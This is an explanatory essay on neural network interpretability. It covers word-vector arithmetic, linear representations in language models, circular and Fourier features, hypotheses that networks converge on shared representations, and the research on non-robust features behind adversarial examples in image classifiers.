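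Unlike the relation between "king" and "queen", "larger than" therefore doesn't need a constant offset. The offset from mouse to dog is (1, 1) and the one from dog to elephant is (2, 1). These differ in length and direction, but both have a positive component along the size direction, which is all that "larger than" requires. Comparing scores also guarantees consistency, because if an elephant scores higher than a dog and a dog higher than a mouse, the elephant must score higher than the mouse.

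The shares of correctly ordered pairs in the table test this relation. The 34 animals make 561 pairs, and the scores put about 415 of them in the same order as people did. Guessing would get half right. Grand and colleagues worked out the human order from average ratings rather than direct comparisons between animals. They compared items only within a category, so the results don't show whether one size scale would rank a dragon against a city.

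The researchers' program, not GloVe, compares an elephant with a mouse by subtracting their positions on the size direction. A language model that answers "Is a dog larger than a mouse?" has to make some comparison itself, but it doesn't have to do so by subtracting these positions.

### Gender in the output of a language model

The idea that networks encode concepts as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) give the best-known formal version for language models, using pairs such as male and female words as examples. They start from how a model chooses the next word. As in skip-gram, the probability of a word is proportional to the exponential of a dot product, but the word's output vector is multiplied by a context vector for the whole text so far instead of the vector of a single input word.

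Suppose that four words have these output vectors, where "roi" and "reine" are French for "king" and "queen":

- king = (0, 0)
- queen = (1, 0)
- roi = (1, 1)
- reine = (2, 1)

The offset from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the offset from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders. One form of the hypothesis is that concepts correspond to parallel offsets like these. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two others: that a researcher can read a concept from the activations with a linear formula, and that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the output.

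Park, Choe and Veitch connect these forms. Under the scoring rule, the log odds of "queen" against "king" are the dot product of the context vector with (1, 0). The same dot product gives the log odds of "reine" against "roi". The female direction among the output vectors therefore also measures the gender expected from the context.

Adding the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" to the context vector can change more than gender. Suppose this difference is (1, 0) and the difference between "roi" and "king" is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it does the same for "roi" against "king", because (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1. The output becomes both more female and more French. Adding (1, −1) works better because it changes the gender without changing the language, since (1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1 and (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0.

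Gender and language are "causally separable", meaning that one can change without affecting the other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes Park, Choe and Veitch's "causal inner product", which replaces the dot product and makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are perpendicular under this product, which also converts the reading direction (1, 0) into the changing direction (1, −1).

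We can replace the dot product because training doesn't fix the ordinary angles between output vectors. For example, we could move the four words to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and adjust every context vector to compensate. All the probabilities would stay the same, but the female and French directions would now be perpendicular. Parallel offsets stay parallel under any such change of coordinates.

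*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports an "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, if several models give the same probabilities, linear properties such as regular offsets hold in all of them or in none. This may help explain why these offsets recur in different models.

The formal version covers much less than people often take the hypothesis to claim. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method works only for two-way concepts whose pairs differ in a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one item). Gender fits this well, but size doesn't, because no swap of one output word for another corresponds to being slightly larger. *Beyond the Black Box* cites evidence that language models encode other graded quantities, such as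 places and dates, along directions. That evidence comes from fitting a linear formula to activations and known answers, so it also starts with quantities that people chose.

As of September 2026, researchers still disagreed about what the hypothesis means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. For example, if we treat the two sets of coordinates for king, queen, roi and reine as equivalent, the ordinary angle between the gender and language directions has no meaning.

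### Reading a concept and changing it

An intervention can give better evidence of use than a reading can. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the basic condition for a two-way attribute, using ℓ for the activations, d for the attribute's direction and α for the amount added:

P(attribute present | ℓ + αd) > P(attribute present | ℓ)

This condition is easy to meet close to the output. In the king and queen example, any vector whose first coordinate is positive raises the odds of "queen" against "king" because of how the scoring rule works. The result is more informative if the same vector also works for word pairs that weren't used to find it, and if it leaves separable concepts such as language unchanged. In earlier layers, the rest of the network acts on the altered activations, so the scoring rule alone can't guarantee success.

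A formula that accurately reads a property from a network's activations may not show how to change the network's output. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested probes, which are small models that learn to predict a property from a network's activations. The researchers edited the activations to make the probe predict a different value, and this always succeeded. If the network used the property the way the probe did, its output should have changed to the answer that matched the new value. The output changed, but hardly ever to that answer. It also changed when the probe was for a variable that should have had no effect.

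This result shows why we need separate tests for whether a probe can accurately read a property from a network's activations and whether the network uses that property. It doesn't show that the network didn't use the properties, because the edits may have produced activations unlike any it normally has, and so disrupted its computation in general. The probes were also non-linear, so the result doesn't count directly against simple directions. The scores of Grand and colleagues and the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues are also readings rather than tests of use, although they are linear.

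A successful intervention doesn't show that the network represents the concept as a single feature. Adding a gender vector might make the output more female by changing several narrower features together, such as those for pronouns, first names and clothing.

A layer can also store many narrower features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that people often confuse: that a layer's activations are a sum of features, each multiplied by its own direction, and that a linear formula can recover each feature from that sum. Even if both are true, the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The few directions that people have named could therefore be a tiny share of what a layer encodes, although a model may not use this extra capacity.

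### Weekdays and months on circles

Some concepts need more than one direction. The months, for example, form a circle in word vectors. Karkada and colleagues explained why, after other researchers had found such circles in language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a two-dimensional pattern is a single feature rather than two simpler ones.

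Engels and colleagues call a two-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its two coordinates vary independently or are separate features that are never active together. They suggest the latitude and longitude of places as a possible example of independent coordinates. They count a circle as one irreducible feature because its coordinates depend on each other however it is rotated. On a circle of radius one, for example, the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1, and must be 1 or −1 when the first is 0.

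Researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, rather than building them from lists of weekdays. They grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. An autoencoder could describe a circle with just two entries, but both would have to be active for nearly every day, which its training discourages. It tends instead to learn many entries spread around the circle, such as one for Monday and another for Tuesday. Someone who looked at the entries one by one would find several clearly labelled features and could miss the circle that connects them.

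Engels and colleagues grouped the entries and found days and months arranged in order around circles in both models, and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. People still influenced the selection, because the method produces many groups and the researchers highlighted those they could interpret.

A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. If the seven days are spaced evenly around it, moving forward one day is a turn of about 51 degrees, and three days is about 154 degrees. The three-day turn takes Saturday to Tuesday, with no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did such sums with days and months. They report that the models use the circles as the basic units of computation in these tasks. This is stronger evidence that a model uses a feature than scores along a direction can provide, but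 it covers only these tasks.

The circles are still linear in a broader sense, because each lies in a flat plane within the space of activations. Engels and colleagues accept this and keep the idea that activations are sums of features. They reject only the claim that every feature lies along a single line. The weekday circle also matches a human concept at least as well as the gender direction does, since people think of the week as a cycle too.

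Researchers still disagree about the shape that the weekdays form. Engels and colleagues report that the circles represent time as continuous, so positions between two days would be meaningful. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), whose title describes a different shape, re-examined the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B using 6,720 sentences that express uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves."

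Uncertainty is a good test because two simple accounts predict different activations. Suppose a flight is equally likely to leave on Monday or Wednesday. If the model moved along the circle to represent this, the activation would land on Tuesday, when the flight never leaves. If it averaged the two days, the activation would point towards Tuesday but lie inside the circle, about 62% of the way from the centre to the edge. Later layers could use that distance to detect that the day is uncertain. A test using only sentences that name a single day could not separate the two accounts, because each day has the same position under both.

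## Does training require human concepts?

Gender, size and the days of the week are human concepts, and trained models encode all of them in ways that researchers can find. Perhaps no network could do well without such features, or perhaps researchers found them because they looked for concepts they already had. The argument that training does not require human concepts has three premises:

1. Training rewards correct predictions, whether or not people could understand how the network makes them.
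2. Many different internal encodings give the same predictions.
3. Where people solve a task with one set of concepts, a network can solve it with another.

If all three are true, a network can get a perfect score with features that don't match the concepts people use for the same task.

### Rewarding predictions alone

The loss contains no term for intelligibility, and the mathematics of what networks can compute doesn't require it either. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, whether or not people can understand that function.

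One objection is that human categories are among the most useful regularities in the data, because people write the text and choose the labels, so a network that doesn't encode them will predict badly. Suppose that the next pronoun after "king" is "he" in 90% of cases and "she" in 10%, that the reverse is true for "queen", and that the two nouns are equally common. A network that doesn't encode gender can do no better than give each pronoun a probability of 50%. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right word, its average loss is 0.69. A network that encodes gender can give probabilities of 90% and 10%, for an average loss of 0.33. Training therefore favours encoding gender, even though the loss has no term for it.

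Pierucci and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the features of language models to overlap a lot with human concepts, because the models learn from human text and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences.

But the loss rewards the network for having this information, however it is stored. A network could also reach 0.33 by storing a separate fact about pronouns for each noun, with no general feature for gender. A shared feature also works for rare nouns, which is a good reason to expect one, but this makes the human concept useful to the network, not necessary. The data may also contain useful regularities that nobody has named, and training favours learning those for the same reason.

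Chess strengthens the objection because a network learned human chess concepts without human examples. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, but in 2021 McGrath and colleagues found a broad range of human chess concepts in its network, in a study quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* The rules of chess may be enough to make those concepts useful. However, the researchers probed only for concepts that chess players already had, so the study doesn't show what else the network had learned.

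### Many encodings, the same predictions

Word2vec's predictions depend only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors (the output vectors of the neighbouring words). Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) show in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that this leaves the vectors largely undetermined.

Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Multiply every word vector v by A, and every context vector v′ by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ, which is A⁻¹ with its rows and columns swapped. The new dot product is

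(A⁻ᵀv′)ᵀ(Av) = v′ᵀA⁻¹Av = v′ᵀv

where v′ᵀv is another way to write v′ · v. The two matrices cancel, so every dot product stays the same, and with it every predicted probability and the loss. The result also holds for GloVe and latent semantic analysis. With 300 coordinates, A has 90,000 entries that we can choose almost freely. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the same freedom for skip-gram with negative sampling.

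Regular offsets survive the change. If queen = king − man + woman, then multiplying both sides by A gives

A·queen = A·king − A·man + A·woman

The four words still form a parallelogram, but the coordinates can lose their meaning. Suppose that the first coordinate stands for being royal and the second for being female, and that A turns every vector by 45 degrees. It sends (x, y) to (0.71x − 0.71y, 0.71x + 0.71y):

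| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| queen | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| man | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| woman | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself, so the context vectors turn by 45 degrees too. If the context vector for "she" was (0, 2), it becomes (−1.41, 1.41). Its dot product is 2 with "queen" and −2 with "king" before and after the rotation. The arithmetic also still gives "queen", since (1.41, 0) − (0, −1.41) + (−1.41, 0) = (0, 1.41).

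But the first coordinate is now positive for "king", negative for "woman" and zero for "queen" and "man", a grouping that matches no ordinary concept.

A matrix that stretches the space also changes how similar the words appear. If we triple the second coordinate of the original word vectors and divide the context vectors' second coordinate by three, the predictions stay the same, but the cosine similarity of "king" and "queen" falls from 0 to −0.8. Carrington and colleagues point out that only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarity. They raised the rank correlation of word2vec vectors with people's similarity ratings from 0.70 to 0.80 by rescaling the vectors' coordinates. They chose the scales using the same ratings, so the new vectors may be no better in general. Still, two sets of vectors can make identical predictions and score quite differently on a test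 of word meaning.

The rotated vectors still have a gender direction. It was (0, 1) and is now (−0.71, 0.71), and gender is as easy to read from it as before. If a feature is a property of the input, both sets of vectors carry the same features. The derivation therefore shows that a single *coordinate* need not match a human concept, but it does not show this for features.

The rotation argument also applies only to models that use nothing but dot products. Other architectures leave less freedom to rotate the activations. Suppose a layer applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, to the activations (1, −1). The result is (1, 0). If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees first, they become about (1.41, 0), ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotated network computes something different, so such a layer can favour encodings that give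 a feature its own unit.

Training can narrow the choice too. A network might multiply its input by a weight e and then by a weight w, on a task that requires ew = 6. The pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) give the same predictions. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second. The smallest possible sum is 12, with both weights at about 2.45. Without weight decay, the result depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps e² − w² constant, so a network that starts at e = 2 and w = 1 ends near 2.77 and 2.16.

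In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) study a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They prove that without weight decay, two training runs from different random starts generally learn different distances between inputs, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, the distances converge as the data grows. The theorems cover only this simple model, and several of their predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

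The objection is right that training doesn't treat all encodings equally. But weight decay penalises large weights regardless of whether the concepts they encode are familiar to people. It doesn't distinguish the royal and female coordinates from their rotated versions, because a rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. To argue from this objection that training requires human concepts, one would still have to show that the encodings training favours are also the ones people use.

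### Adding hours with sines and cosines

Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, supports the argument better because the network's features differ from those people use. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models, to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again at 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

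Its method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the example of 8 + 6, which is 2. The network's method has three steps:

1. Turn each hour into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour, and represent it by its cosine and sine. Eight is 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and six is 180 degrees, or (−1, 0).
2. Combine these numbers using the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. Together they give the position of two o'clock, at 60 degrees.
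3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this position. Two o'clock scores 1, the highest possible value.

Unlike a person, the network never computes the sum, 14, or subtracts 12. The drawback is that one o'clock and three o'clock score 0.87, only slightly less than the right answer. The network deals with this by running the calculation at several frequencies and adding up the scores. At a frequency of five, for example, each hour is worth 150 degrees instead of 30:

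| Answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer's lead over the runner-up grows from 0.13 to 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The researchers tested this account by altering the network's computation as well as by reading its weights. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five predicted cosines, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

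The network also used two methods in turn, both with perfect training accuracy. It first memorised the training pairs and did badly on unseen pairs. It got nearly all of the unseen pairs right only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Two networks with perfect training accuracy can therefore work quite differently inside, although in this case testing on new pairs shows the difference.

Angles, sines and cosines are also human concepts, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method only because mathematicians had already invented Fourier analysis, which describes patterns as sums of waves. The example supports the premise that a network can do the same task with a different set of concepts, but it is poor evidence for features that people couldn't understand.

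Another worry is that training may allow few alternatives to these features. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain why such features emerge reliably from random starting weights. If they do, that limits the claim that a trained network could use many different encodings. But it supports the claim that features need not match human concepts, because training then reliably produces a method that people don't use.

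But networks don't always use the same circuit. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks similar to Nanda's often average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. On a clock, 8 + 6 and 12 + 2 both give 2, but the average of 8 and 6 points towards seven o'clock, while the average of 12 and 2 points towards one o'clock. Later steps therefore have to treat opposite directions alike.

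McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these solutions are two versions of one. They compare the shared method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify the hour. For 8 + 6, both remainders are 2, and the only hour that fits is two o'clock. The networks do something similar with groups of numbers that are only approximately equivalent. Whether two networks use the same features can therefore depend on how abstractly we describe them.

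### The case for convergence

Several hypotheses hold that capable networks learn much the same things because the world, or the tasks, leave few good alternatives. If people have learned the same things too, human concepts might be nearly unavoidable in practice, even though the loss doesn't require them.

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, most directly links what networks learn to human concepts. Wentworth proposes that most systems have compact summaries, that a wide variety of learners would arrive at roughly the same ones, and that these are the concepts people use in everyday thought. A litre of gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, capture almost everything about it that matters at a distance. If he is right, a network would learn "tree", as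 a child does, because knowing that something is a tree predicts a great deal about it.

This is a good reason to expect human concepts for ordinary objects. It is less convincing for tasks that people rarely perform or signals they can't perceive, because people had no chance to develop concepts for them. Whether a summary is good also depends on what one wants to predict. Modular addition has a compact solution that differs from the one people use.

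In 2020, Olah and colleagues speculated that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, based on a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, that recurred in several image classifiers. This claim, called universality, is about networks alone. Modular addition became a test case, and the results were mixed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's analysis to other mathematical operations. According to McCracken and colleagues, later researchers trained networks under identical conditions to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list) but interpreted the circuits differently. So even in tiny networks, researchers can disagree about whether a common solution exists.

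*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim. It proposes that networks trained on different data, including images and text, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar encodings. Fewer encodings work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best encoding. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

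Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world. Suppose a camera and a writer record the same events, and each event has exactly one image and one description. Any two events then co-occur as often in the images as in the descriptions, so their pointwise mutual information is the same in both. A model trained to tell pairs that really co-occur from random ones, as word2vec is, learns dot products that match these values, apart from a constant. The image model and the text model therefore represent the same events as similar. They acknowledge that real images and descriptions don't correspond one to one, noting that a sentence can't convey everything about seeing a solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the hypothesis itself, arguing that a statistical model of reality is not a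 representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

For evidence, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

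### Shared neighbours, but perhaps not shared distances

Measures of agreement between networks can rise for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons. Some measures give higher scores by chance when the vectors have more coordinates. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to score high by chance.

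Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the pairs, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole comparison. If only 5% of shuffled scores exceed 0.30, they rescale the scores so that 0.30 becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. An observed score of 0.40 then becomes (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

The correction weakened the evidence for overall convergence. One widely used measure, centered kernel alignment, compares the similarities among all inputs at once. After the correction, the correlation between its scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They present this as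 a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-text pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

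As of October 2026, the dispute remains open, and convergence on distances could still turn out to be real. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the finer scale of the comparison. They also show that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend, because the score expected by chance can grow faster with model size than the observed score. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, agreement with vision models still increased with language model size.

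### Agreement among models and agreement with people

None of these measurements compares a network with a person. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on the same distinction even if people had no adequate description of it. Modular addition is nearly an example, because the networks have in common the use of sines and cosines, which people can describe but don't use for adding.

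The hypotheses also differ in what they claim about people:

| Hypothesis | What different networks share | Claim about people |
|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Compact summaries of the world | People use the same summaries |
| Universality | Features and circuits | None |
| Platonic | A statistical model of reality | Likeness to brains is supporting evidence |
| Aristotelian | Which inputs are neighbours | None |

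There is some evidence that networks' representations agree with people's. Huh and colleagues found that the distances between colours in language models roughly match how similar the colours look to people, as do distances computed from which colours occur together in photographs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) cites work by Hosseini and colleagues that linked agreement across networks to how well the networks predict brain responses. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if the Platonic hypothesis extends to brains, larger models and models trained on several kinds of data should resemble brains more closely.

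Brain responses aren't concepts, though. A network could predict activity in the visual system by tracking image properties that nobody can name, just as people see well without knowing how their vision works. Colours are better evidence because people name and compare them, but colour is a narrow domain.

Networks can also agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. Those trained on photographs and sentences produced by people will share whatever those people chose to record. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could make networks converge on human-like features even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the measured agreement reflects accidental correlations rather than a shared reality.

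Similar neighbours do not imply similar features either. Two networks could place the same pictures of cats together, one because of the animals' shape and the other because of their fur. To compare features, researchers have to find out what each network uses, as Nanda and colleagues did.

### What king and queen contribute

Pierucci and colleagues use the king and queen sum as an early demonstration that a relation people describe in words can appear as a regular pattern among vectors. The sum supports that claim, within the limits of the analogy test. It is much less helpful for their next question, which is whether models also use distinctions that no human concept describes.

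The gender offset fits both the premise that training rewards only prediction and the objection to that premise equally well. The offset arose without anyone rewarding it, but the training text already marked gender.

Many encodings give the same predictions because of the algebra of dot products, and this would still be true if word vectors had no regular offsets. Word-vector arithmetic is therefore almost no evidence about whether such encodings exist. Every re-mixing also preserves an exact parallelogram, so finding one doesn't show which of the possible encodings the model has.

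If anything, word-vector arithmetic suggests that models solve tasks with human concepts, but it is weak evidence. Gender helps the model predict words such as "he" and "she", much as it helps a reader. Someone who thinks that nearly all features match human concepts would expect the model to learn gender, and so would someone who thinks that only a tenth do, because gender would surely be among that tenth. The result therefore does little to settle their disagreement.

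The best evidence here that training doesn't require human concepts comes from a network trained on addition modulo 113. Nothing in its training ruled out adding the numbers and subtracting 113 when the sum was 113 or more, but it learned to use sines and cosines instead.

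## Features that people do not see

The addition network uses sines and cosines in an unexpected place, but any mathematician can recognise them. Other networks rely on properties of their inputs that people looking at the same inputs miss. The usual phrase for such properties, "beyond human perception", covers three different cases:

- The signal is too faint to see, like noise spread thinly over a photograph.
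- The pattern is large enough to see, but nobody has noticed it or knows what it indicates.
- People do notice the pattern, but only after someone has taught them to look for it.

Teaching can help people notice a pattern they used to overlook, but not a signal below the limits of eyesight. Telling these cases apart requires experiments on people as well as networks, but much of the research includes experiments only on networks.

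### Altering a picture without changing how it looks

The evidence on faint signals comes from adversarial examples, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after someone adds noise to it. Making one is somewhat like training, except that the attack keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. It changes them in small steps to make a wrong label more probable, while keeping the total change below a limit.

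Tiny changes can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of 0.009 in one of these numbers is a little over two levels on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Suppose that a unit's weights are all +1 or −1. Raising each number by 0.009 where the weight is positive, and lowering it by the same amount where the weight is negative, increases the unit's weighted sum by 3,072 × 0.009, or about 28. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.5.

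This explains how a network can react strongly to something invisible, but not why training would give it weights that make it react this way. Many researchers saw adversarial examples as flaws, caused for instance by quirks of the training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit real patterns that also help the network classify ordinary pictures.

Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for the picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker alters every picture in the most damaging way allowed.

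Suppose a feature for ear shape is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and an attack can shift it by at most 0.1. The average falls from 1 to 0.9, so the feature is robust. A feature for a faint texture might have an average of 0.5, but if an attack can shift it by 2, the average falls to −1.5 and the feature points to the wrong animal. Both features help with ordinary pictures, so ordinary training rewards a network for using either one.

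### Learning from the wrong labels

To test whether the invisible patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that look mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original pictures with the right labels.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. A picture of a dog might get the target "frog".
3. They altered the picture until the classifier labelled it "frog". On CIFAR-10, the altered picture had to stay within a distance of 0.5 of the original, which comes to about 0.009 per number if the change is spread evenly. People still see a dog.
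4. They stored the altered picture with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested it on unaltered pictures with the right labels.

If the alterations were meaningless, the new network would have learned nothing about real frogs, since nearly all of its "frogs" looked like other things. Yet it classified many ordinary pictures correctly. The second collection in the results, Restricted ImageNet, has larger photographs in nine groups of animals:

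| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results on CIFAR-10 are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are the same size, so guessing scores 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, more than half of the original categories are breeds of dog. If the test pictures have the same proportions, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%.

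The last row gives the strongest evidence, although its scores are the lowest. With fixed targets, every dog is labeled "frog", every frog is labeled "horse", and so on. The visible shapes predict the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would classify real dogs as frogs and get almost everything wrong. A score of 43.7% means the network learned a good deal from the faint signal even though an obvious one was available.

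Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the faint signals. They first used adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attacker keeps altering, so that only robust features help. Then they built a new set of pictures that kept mainly the features this network used. An ordinary network trained on the new set scored 85.4% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures. Under an attack with a limit of 0.25, half the earlier limit, it got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures.

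These experiments nearly meet the definition of a feature as a property that a network both encodes and uses. The first network's output changed when the researchers changed the signal, and the second network's success shows that the signal also occurs in real photographs.

### Real patterns or by-products of training

The altered pictures may contain more of the visible features than they seem to. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. With random labels, half the cats keep the label "cat" and have a value of 1.1, while the other half are labelled "dog" and have a value of 0.9. Multiplying by the label (+1 for "cat", −1 for "dog") gives 1.1 and −0.9, which average 0.1, so the feature is slightly useful and a network could learn from it. With fixed wrong labels, every cat gives −0.9, so the feature is misleading.

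Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a simple classifier on ten robust features only. The classifier scored 23.5% when trained on the CIFAR-10 set with random targets, and 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the set with fixed targets. Robust features may therefore explain part of the 63.3%, but he found no sign that they explain any of the 43.7%.

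Another objection is that the wrong labels come from a classifier trained on the right ones, so the experiment may only show one network passing on what it had learned to another. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner reports that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this point. They replied that the information could only have passed through the non-robust features, because the altered pictures had nothing else in common with their new labels.

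Buckner doubts that every feature must be either a real pattern or random noise. A feature could also be an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from how an instrument processes a signal. For example, a passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch because of the Doppler effect. Someone unaware of the effect will conclude that the horn has changed its note, while someone who knows about it can use the shift to calculate the train's speed. Non-robust features might likewise predict labels well but mislead anyone who takes them for properties of the animals.

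Buckner also gives an example of real features that most people can't see. Many birds, and a few people, have four kinds of colour-detecting cells instead of three, so they see contrasts in plumage that other people can't. To tell real features from artefacts, Buckner suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data, because a pattern that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of one.

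Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test of this kind. They made one set of pictures that kept the robust features of a trained classifier and another that kept its non-robust features. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that need none:

- Contrastive learning gives similar activations to different versions of the same picture.
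- Masked image modelling fills in missing patches.
- Diffusion removes noise that the researchers have added.

Li and colleagues then tested how well a linear classifier could read the correct classes from the activations. They divided its accuracy with the altered pictures by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural pictures. For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

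Their result weakens the idea that any good learner would pick up these patterns, but it doesn't settle whether classifiers use them. The result is also biased, because the non-robust features came from a classifier trained with labels, and training with labels was the method they then suited best.

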